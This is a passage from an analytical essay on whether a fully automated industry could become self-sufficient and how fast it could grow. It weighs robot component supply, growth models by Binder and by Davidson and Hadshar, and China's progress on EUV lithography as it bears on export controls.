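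Denain and Rivière then divided the world's annual output of each major component by the number that one humanoid needs. This calculation applies the import limit from the closure formula to one part at a time.

| Component | Humanoids per year that current world output could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
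| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. The humanoid in Epoch's calculation uses six, which gives the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year. It also uses four cycloidal reducers, and the world's output of about 2 million a year gives the same limit.

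The real limits are lower, because the calculation assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer. They would fall further if much of the industry adopted hands as complex as those of Optimus, since each robot might then need three times as many reducers or more. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring, however, are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust the supply.

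Reducers are a much weaker chokepoint than EUV machines because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. A government that withheld reducers might slow a rival's robot industry for a few years, but probably not for decades.

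These estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots. They assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

### Robot production in late 2026

Production has grown a lot since Epoch's estimate, but estimates of how much differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different counts for the first half of 2026. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives a fourth, from the research firm IDC, and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan gives a fifth.

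| Who counted | Humanoids, first half of 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese companies only |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | Includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed robots |

Different definitions of a humanoid seem to explain some of the disagreement. Only 6,000 of the robots in Frost & Sullivan's count were full-size humanoids with AI that lets them act on what they sense.

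Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is as many as Epoch estimated for the whole of 2025, and it brings the total since January to more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, roughly a tenth of what the supply of reducers would allow. Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, so these robots are doing little to expand industry.

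Robotic arms are more relevant to industry, and China's output of them is rising too. According to Kanchwala, official statistics show that China made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5 per cent on a year earlier. This is more than Epoch's figure for robotic arms worldwide in 2025, so the Chinese statistics presumably cover more kinds of machine.

The most dramatic figure in circulation is for Tesla's Optimus robot. In October, the headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* added that Optimus production was ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week". Tesla has not claimed to be near that rate. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that 20,000 a week is the rate for which Tesla designed its line in Fremont, California. Musk told investors that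 reaching it would take at least a year, possibly longer, because parts of the design were still changing. Tesla's written update for the same quarter called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production rate (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). In December, Musk repeated that production at scale would come in late 2027, again without giving a number (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

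The best available figure for Tesla's actual output of Optimus robots is several hundred a week in August, up from a few dozen a week in the spring. The headline rate is dozens of times higher. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the report by The Information that gives the output figures. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. A few work in supervised areas of its factories, on tasks Tesla has specifically programmed them to do.

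The design rate of Tesla's line is about a million robots a year. At that rate, if Optimus used as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the robot in Epoch's calculation, Tesla alone would need twice the world's current output of both.

### Is any country closed?

A country can make far more kinds of things than a company can. China is the most obvious candidate for making all its own parts, since it does almost a third of the world's manufacturing. It also accounted for 77.9 per cent of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026).

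But China is not closed. In 2024 it imported about $385 billion worth of chips, more than it spent on foreign crude oil. Many of those chips left the country inside phones and computers, but Chinese industry also needs foreign chips for its own use. China also imports over 70 per cent of its crude oil and most of its iron ore.

The United States produces more of its own energy but relies on other countries for many minerals. In 2024 it imported its entire supply of 15 non-fuel minerals and more than half its supply of about 30 others, according to the US Geological Survey. The 15 included manganese, which steelmakers need, and gallium and tantalum, which go into electronics. The country also depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch lithography machines.

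Trade figures can exaggerate this kind of dependence. China has plenty of iron ore, but it is low-grade, and Australian ore is cheaper. China could replace imports by using more of its own ore and making more liquid fuel from coal, but both would cost more. Trade figures can also understate dependence. Imports to the United States are equivalent to only about 14 per cent of its GDP, but that figure, like any average closure ratio, does not show which imports industry cannot do without.

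The world economy is still the smallest system known to make everything it needs, but this is not strong evidence that a smaller one is impossible. Countries specialise because it is cheaper, and a country that tried to make everything would have to take workers away from whatever they do best. Cheap robot labour would reduce that cost, and a country that feared being cut off from imports might accept the rest. But robots would not supply missing ore, and they could build a lithography machine only if a person or an AI worked out how.

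The number of robots the world makes is a poor measure of progress towards closure, because an industry could make millions of humanoids a year and still buy every chip and reducer. Tracking which parts a company or country has stopped buying would be more informative. For example, Musk expects Tesla to make more of the circuit boards itself for the next version of Optimus. That would be a small step towards closure, although Tesla would still buy the chips on those boards until it had a working chip plant.

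## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

No country has a closed industry, but we can estimate how fast one would grow from how much equipment existing factories need to make more equipment. Most estimates that assume full automation give a doubling time of about a year, whereas physical output today takes decades to double. The estimates are based on a model of economic growth that von Neumann published in 1937.

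### An economy with one product

Suppose an industry makes a single product that serves as both its raw material and its equipment. Three numbers determine how fast it can grow:

- *y*, the output that each unit of equipment produces in a year
- *a*, the share of output that the industry uses up as inputs
- *d*, the fraction of its equipment that wears out each year

If the industry reinvests everything left over, its equipment grows at the rate

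*g* = *y*(1 − *a*) − *d*

Let *y* be 1.2, *a* be 0.4 and *d* be 0.1. An industry with $100 million of equipment then produces $120 million of goods a year. It uses up $48 million of them as inputs and needs $10 million to replace worn-out equipment, so it can add $62 million of new equipment. Its growth rate, *g*, is 0.62 a year. New equipment starts producing as soon as it is ready, so the growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2/*g*, or about 1.1 years.

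In this simple economy, *g* is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can sustain by reinvesting all its output. Real economies grow far more slowly. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little at present, because nobody would be available to run the extra factories.

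### Why one mix of industries grows fastest

A real economy has many products, and growth depends on having them in the right proportions. Suppose there are only factories, which make machines, and mines, which supply materials. To make $1 of machines a year, a factory needs $1 of equipment and uses 50 cents of materials. A mine needs $1 of equipment to produce $1 of materials a year. All the equipment consists of machines, and a tenth of it wears out each year. The table shows what an economy with $150 million of equipment can do, depending on how it divides the equipment between factories and mines.

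| Equipment in factories ($m) | Equipment in mines ($m) | Machines built per year ($m) | Left after replacing wear ($m) | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 35 | 0.23 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 85 | 0.57 |
| 125 | 25 | 50 | 35 | 0.23 |

The economy grows fastest with two dollars in factories for every dollar in mines. Too many mines would leave some materials unused, and too few would leave some factories idle. An economy that starts with the wrong mix can add new machines to whichever sector is short of them until it reaches the best ratio, so its long-run growth rate doesn't depend on its starting mix.

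The same reasoning works for any number of sectors. Let *x* be a list of what each sector produces in a year. On a path of steady growth with no consumption, the output of every sector has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is what the sectors use up as inputs, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. Only one value of *g*, the von Neumann growth rate, allows every sector to produce a positive amount, and the corresponding *x* is the fastest-growing mix. With a single sector, the equation reduces to the earlier formula.

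The numbers in *A* come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include electricity and ore. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points, but it covered only five years, during which the structure of the economy stayed roughly the same.

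### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wrote the article on an industrial explosion and the longer series behind it, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. For the series, Binder solved the equation for 398 sectors of the US economy, using 2017 input-output tables from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency. The agency also publishes the value of private industry's equipment and buildings, about $27 trillion, and how quickly they lose value. Binder added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, since private industry depends on them too.

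The calculation assumes that robots and AI can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If this labour were free and factories kept their current hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. Robots can work through the night, so Binder also used surveys of how much more factories could produce with longer hours. Running around the clock raises the rate to 0.85 with realistic stops for maintenance, or 1.38 with no stops at all. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between these two figures.

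The next step is to add the cost of robots and computers. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid body costs $30,000, though humanoids typically cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars when the series came out. Working almost continuously, one body replaces about four full-time workers and pays for itself in about six weeks. For AI, Binder uses an estimate that a computer can match a human brain with 10¹⁵ operations a second. A server with eight AI chips, at about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then replace about 130 workers.

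These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 with factories running around the clock, because robots and data centres are a small part of the equipment the economy has to reproduce. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, which still means doubling every year and a half. But the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase may not cover the worst case.

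Construction delays matter more. A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything, and the faster the economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. In the one-product economy, if equipment starts work *L* years after the industry makes it, the growth rate becomes

*g* = *y*(1 − *a*)e^(−*gL*) − *d*

The extra factor appears because the equipment starting work today came from the industry as it was *L* years ago, when it was smaller. With the same numbers as before, a six-month delay cuts growth from 0.62 to 0.47 a year, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.30.

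Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for everything else. Six months is reasonable for a building that takes a year to finish, because builders install some of the materials at the start and some just before the end. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days, and robots could work day and night.

The table adds these costs one at a time, along with an allowance for mining and energy becoming more expensive as the economy expands.

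| | Growth rate, around the clock with stops | Growth rate, without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time | 1.2 years | 9 months |

At these rates, an industry would be a thousand times larger after 7 to 12 years.

The result doesn't seem to depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 sectors. Apart from Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked unreliable, the growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States was 0.54. The calculation did not cover China, the country with the most manufacturing.

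Binder thinks a real automated economy would grow faster than this, because 2017 methods suit human workers. Companies have offices, for example, that machines wouldn't need. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out the equipment and buildings that exist only for people. With factories running around the clock, and before accounting for construction delays, this raises the growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year.

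### If people consume some of the output

All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything, which no society is likely to do. If the owners of the one-product industry consumed half of its surplus, it would grow at 0.31 a year instead of 0.62 and double every 2.2 years instead of every 1.1.

Binder calculates that the American economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. That figure seems to leave out construction delays. A separate estimate in the series includes them, using a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against consumption later. It gives growth of 0.32 to 0.57 a year, or doubling times of 2.2 to 1.2 years. At the slower rate, the economy would take about 22 years to grow a thousandfold.

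Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high. Even the slower figure is very fast by historical standards. An automated economy that doubled every two years could also double the output it provided to people at the same rate.

### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates above apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and no existing economy does. To match that mix, machinery's share of American output would have to rise sixteenfold and the share of basic metals elevenfold. To grow this fast, an economy would first have to expand the industries that make equipment, starting from the little capacity they have.

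Binder modelled this transition with a simplified table of 71 sectors. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, but only two more years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is ambitious but not absurd, since the surge in reducer output that Denain and Rivière think possible would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

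At first, physical goods would become more expensive rather than suddenly abundant, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Other governments would therefore have several years to notice what was happening.

How much the size of the initial investment affects the timing also matters for supply-side controls. Suppose a country diverts a fixed share of its output each year into an automated sector that grows at 0.62 a year, as in the one-product example. The table shows how long the automated sector takes to match the rest of the economy's output.

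| Share of output diverted | Years until the automated sector matches the rest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 10.9 |

Cutting the investment by 90 per cent delays the result by less than four years. The table is optimistic because it assumes that the diverted output consists of the right machines. But if it is roughly right, controls that only reduce how much equipment a country starts with would not delay growth much. A control that kept the country's industry from making everything it needs to reproduce itself could cause a longer delay, because imports would then limit growth.

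The same arithmetic is less reliable for a very small seed. Binder's equation assumes that an industry works equally well at any size, so a steelworks with a millionth of the usual equipment would produce a millionth of the steel. Real steelworks don't scale down like that. A country could probably start with ordinary plants, but someone with 100 tonnes of equipment would need quite different methods, and their growth rate might be quite different too.

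### Two rougher estimates

In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer by two simpler methods. They assumed today's physical technology, with plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

One method compares the value of a factory's equipment with what the factory produces. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, it could in principle pay for a second factory after one year. Davidson and Hadshar applied this to American manufacturing, using Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022. Their note gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both should evidently be in trillions. Binder's total for private equipment and buildings, from the same agency, is $27 trillion. A fifth of that, $5.4 trillion, is a plausible share for manufacturing, while $5.4 billion would be only one part in 5,000. The note also inverts the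 formula for doubling time, which should be capital divided by yearly value added.

Neither slip affects the result, because 5.4 divided by 2.6 is still about two years. If manufacturers reinvested continuously instead of saving up for a whole new set of factories, the same figures would give a doubling time of 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar then considered several adjustments, including the higher cost of building quickly and the ability of automated factories to run at night. They also thought that better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settled on a year or less.

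The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assumed that a robot could do six times as much work, by working day and night and matching the most productive people. It would then earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a cost of $100,000 in five months. They raised this estimate to between one and two years, because a growing industry must build new factories and can't rent time in existing ones. They then lowered it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of what a robot costs today.

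They rightly put less weight on the robot method, since robots are a small part of what an automated economy would have to build. The factory method is better but leaves out mines and power plants. Davidson and Hadshar also credit the idea for it to Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, so it is not independent of Binder's work. The agreement between the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The appendix to the note also gives a more cautious estimate, that the first doublings would probably take a few years each.

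### Could growth speed up to days or weeks?

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve each time production goes through a certain number of doublings. One estimate for the whole economy is three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

If a fully automated industry's doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. In just under six years, the industry doubles 18 times, growing more than 250,000-fold, and its doubling time falls below a week. Nobody has observed a learning curve for robots over close to that range, so this is more an illustration of the assumption than a forecast.

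Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate an upper bound on the speed of growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar argue that it must be physically possible for machines to double in days or weeks too, since these animals have brains and make complete copies of themselves.

But a rat doesn't have to mine ore or make its own tools, and it lives on food that other organisms have made. Binder writes in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures, so nothing like them could power an economy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note objected that a factory running on solar panels can't double faster than the panels generate as much energy as it took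 to make them. Binder answers that lighter, short-lived panels could allow a power system to double in weeks. Vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might hold growth back more than energy does.

Such a speed-up would matter less for supply-side controls than one might expect, because a doubling time of one year is already short compared with the time it takes to replace an EUV machine.

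### Weak links

Many economists expect far slower growth. They usually argue that production needs many tasks, and that the ones machines can't do will hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call such tasks weak links. In the strictest version of the argument, an industry needs every task in fixed proportions. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20 without limit, but nobody did more of the last one, output wouldn't rise at all.

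*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a milder version, in which more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since 1950 and then ran it forward. In their projection, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but very slowly at first. Output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060.

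This contradicts Binder less than it seems to. Jones and Tonetti modelled the gradual automation of a whole economy, including its services, while Binder started with full automation of the work that goes into physical goods. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth on one of their three paths, where machines eventually do every task. If people always do a few of the tasks, long-run growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti found that automation drove most past growth. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, almost none of the growth in business productivity since then would have happened.

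So the disagreement is largely about whether automation will become complete, and when. Jones and Tonetti's forecast of the timing assumes that the past is a good guide. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines already do, and they warn that their numbers are very preliminary. On the other side, an anonymous introduction to a reposted interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), raises the fair objection that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

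Binder replies that if some tasks resist automation, displaced workers could move to those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers from the other 19 could take it up, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. Binder expects that AI could probably do the remaining tasks by then.

A 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. At Binder's growth rates, the industry would reach the limit in three to five years, so people would have that long to automate the rest. The reply also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. This is plausible for threading cables through a machine but much less so for polishing lithography mirrors, which very few people know how to do.

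More generally, if machines can do a share *X* of the work, this argument limits growth to a factor of 1/(1 − *X*). *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post by a manufacturing engineer on the forum LessWrong, disputes the formula on the grounds that sectors don't all have to grow together. Making ten times as much steel doesn't require ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments. A group of industries that supply one another, such as mines, power plants and machine makers, could keep growing while the rest of the economy stayed the same size.

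One reader replied that such a group would be very hard to separate out, because almost everything needs concrete, steel, copper wire and many other staples. To make all of them at competitive prices, the group would have to match the economy of a large country, and the formula would then apply within it. The author agreed that the group would be very big and that the limit would hold at first, but said the group could still be much smaller than all of today's manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods. Nobody in the discussion knew the minimum size, and neither had the NASA team.

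The post is convincing about doctors and lawyers, but it doesn't rule out weak links in physical production. It allows that the self-contained group might still buy semiconductors and rare earths from outside, in which case the group's growth would depend on its suppliers. For supply-side controls, an imported part can therefore be as weak a link as a job that only people can do.

### What 400 sectors cannot show

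Binder's method is poorly suited to finding an imported part of this kind because it assumes an economy with no foreign trade. In effect, it treats everything American industry imports as something the country could make with the methods it already uses for similar goods. An imported lithography machine, for example, is counted as a dollar amount of machinery. The growth rate is therefore an estimate for an industry that has reached closure, and can't be used as evidence that any industry will reach it.

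Sector totals also leave out differences between products. Suppose a machinery sector produces $1 billion of goods a year, and all of them need a type of sensor that only one foreign company makes. The sensors cost $1 million in total. If their price rose tenfold, the sector's costs would go up by less than 1 per cent, and the growth rate would barely change. If the company refused to sell them, the sector would stop producing. An input-output table looks the same in both cases, because it shows how much a sector spends on inputs but not whether it could do without a particular one. Binder's tests have the same weakness, because they make robots or mining several times more expensive but don't make any input unavailable.

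The data on equipment are coarser still. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gave each detailed sector its group's average. A chip plant, for example, is assumed to need the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general. Finer tables can raise the estimated growth rate. For the United States, going from 45 sectors to 398 raised it from 0.54 to 0.61. But even a table with thousands of sectors could miss an essential part that nobody had listed separately.

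Binder has acknowledged a version of this problem. When a reader suggested that chip production might be the main bottleneck, Binder, replying as djbinder, was sceptical because chips account for little of the equipment an automated economy would need. But Binder conceded that the model might miss such a bottleneck if it was hidden within a larger sector, and said this should be easy to fix. Giving chips their own sector probably would be easy, but finding every other part that an industry can't make would take something closer to the complete inventory that the NASA team never had time to compile.

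## Which inputs would stay scarce longest?

However fast an automated industry could grow, it would have to wait for any essential part it couldn't yet make. Advanced chips are probably the hardest input to replace, mostly because of the machines that print them. It is less clear that factories need such chips to copy themselves.

### Three stages of replacement

Replacing an input involves learning the process, building the plant and getting the plant to produce reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these stages take a country five, two and three years. Its replacement time is then

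5 + 2 + 3 = 10 years

If automation shortens every stage, it might fall to

1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 years

The control now holds for about a third as long, but it could give the controller a larger lead. In ten years at 3 per cent growth, the controller's industry would grow by a third. If automation let that industry double every year, it would grow elevenfold in 3.5 years. This assumes the missing input holds the target back in the meantime.

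The saving also depends on shortening all three stages. If AI cut the learning stage to one year but building and reaching reliable output took as long as before, replacement would still take six years.

Moving EUV lithography from the first prototypes to commercial production took 13 of the 22 years of ASML's programme, longer than any earlier stage. ASML's *Making EUV* dates the first EUV images in the Netherlands to 1990 and the start of the company's programme to 1997. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in commercial production in 2019 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

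A company that already knows a process can build another plant without repeating the learning stage. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process it had already run in Taiwan and machines from its usual suppliers. A self-replicating industry would be in a similar position once it had one working chip plant and could make the equipment inside it, so learning would delay only the first plant.

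### The longest chain

A country can work on replacing several inputs at once, so its total wait depends on the slowest one. If motors take two years, gears three and chips ten, the country waits ten years, not fifteen.

When each step depends on the one before, their times add up. Engineers can't test a lithography machine without its mirrors, and a chip plant can't tune its process until it has the machine. If the mirrors take four years, the rest of the machine takes three more, and tuning takes another three, chips take ten years however quickly the country learns to make everything else.

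An industry therefore reaches closure only when it has finished its longest chain of dependent steps. Shortening that chain can make another one the longest. If automation cut the wait for chips to 3.5 years but opening a new mine still took six, the industry would wait six years for the mine.

### What more intelligence may not speed up

AI is already shortening some of the chip design work. Nvidia used to need eight engineers for ten months to adapt its library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware reports that a single graphics processor can now do this overnight.

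Physical work is harder to compress. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip plant in the United States has described several delays that would remain even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed:

- A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a plant makes many chips at once, can take months to go from bare silicon to finished chips.
- An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation at the chip plant.
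- Some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months.
- Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength.

The production run may be the most important of these delays, because chipmakers learn by repeating it. Each wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 might cause a defect in step 350. Some defects appear only when a plant is making wafers in volume. If a run takes three months and engineers need eight rounds of trials, each based on the results of the last, the trials will take two years however quickly an AI analyses the results.

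A chipmaker can shorten this somewhat. It can try many settings in the same round, put test wafers through only some of the steps, or move them to the front of every queue. Better simulation could reduce the number of rounds. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, found that companies could probably bring new chips into mass production faster by spending more than currently makes commercial sense. A government trying to escape a control might well pay for that. But Negele looked at new designs made with existing processes, and a country without foreign tools would have to develop the process as well.

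Robots might help less than expected, because the most advanced chip plants already run almost automatically, with people mainly maintaining and repairing the machines. Production of the mirrors in EUV machines is also partly automated. The German company ZEISS polishes them with robots and makes the final corrections with ion beams. It still needs more than a year to make one of the latest mirrors, according to an interview in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*.

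### Inside an EUV machine

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The best machines of the previous generation, DUV, use 193-nanometre light, while EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

Producing this light is difficult. ASML describes how its source does it:

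1. A generator fires tiny drops of molten tin at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each drop into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse vaporises the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light.
4. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second.

The German company TRUMPF makes the 30-kilowatt laser, which ZEISS calls the most powerful industrial laser in the world. The source has to hit almost every tin drop twice and keep tin from building up on the mirror that collects the light.

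All materials, including air and glass, absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has a coating of more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, to reflect as much of the light as possible. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre, according to ZEISS. The mirrors also have to stay almost perfectly still. The optics that project the pattern onto the wafer have about 20,000 parts, by ZEISS's count, and weigh two tonnes.

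Even with these mirrors, less than 1 per cent of the energy from the source reaches the wafer, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis of export controls from a Washington research institute. A machine with a weak source is therefore slow. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, and anyone copying them would have to keep up with further improvements. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the company has reached 1,000 watts in a pre-series machine and expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030.

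The supply chain may be as hard to copy as the machine. Low and colleagues count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 companies that supply ASML. ASML's contracts stop its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML also owns 24.9 per cent of the ZEISS subsidiary that makes the optics, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes the light source. So a country that can't buy an EUV machine can't openly buy the parts that are hardest to make either.

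Some of the knowledge exists mainly in people's heads. Members of China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

### China's lithography programme in late 2026

China's most advanced chips come from ASML's immersion machines, a type of DUV machine that prints finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can go finer still by exposing the same layer several times. This is how SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached the 7 nm generation without EUV. (The names of generations, such as 7 nm and 5 nm, no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of a chip.)

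Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm, plans to make about five Chinese immersion machines this year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first should go to SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers by the end of the year, but the machines need more testing. JP Morgan analysts noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones fit for mass production, which depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Yield is the share of chips that work, and overlay is how accurately one layer lines up with the next.

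Nobody has published such figures for the Chinese machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites a comparison of an earlier Chinese prototype with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. The new machines depend on components from Japan. Late deliveries have limited this year's output to about five machines, and Japan could restrict the components in future. So China has replaced a foreign machine with a domestic one that still contains vitamin parts.

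Chinese EUV lithography is much further off. In October, Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The prototype has not yet made a chip.

In the same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. ASML's sources deliver 40 times as much power. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, according to Tom's Hardware. Both groups would still need to fit their sources into working machines.

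*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also gives a reason to be wary of the announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless.

Forecasts of when China will catch up differ partly because they refer to different milestones. The table includes UBS's forecasts, from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and the prototype dates from TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

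| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese target | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use of immersion machines for 7 nm chips | Around 2035 |
| UBS | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
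| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use of EUV machines | 2037 to 2039 |

An EUV prototype could print a chip in 2030 and still be years from commercial use, so the EUV dates conflict less than they seem to. The two immersion forecasts are harder to reconcile. Low and colleagues published theirs in June, before the news about Aishengna, so the date they predict may be somewhat too late.

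Low and colleagues based their EUV dates on how long ASML took to get from prototype to large-scale use, which they put at 12 to 14 years. They suggest China might be faster because it knows which approaches worked and can skip dead ends, such as ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin. It can also hire people from ASML, take apart older machines and spend heavily without needing a profit. But they also suggest China might be slower, because its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them, which gives domestic toolmakers less chance to learn from real production. China's suppliers are also less experienced. The country has barely started work on EUV photoresist, and a domestic machine that needed Japanese photoresist would still be vulnerable to controls.

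*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that replicating the whole AI chip supply chain would take over a decade, even for a technologically advanced country. The writers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to halt AI development and offer their ideas as first drafts. Their guess is consistent with the shorter EUV forecasts, but all of these judgements rely on the history of one company, so the agreement isn't strong evidence.

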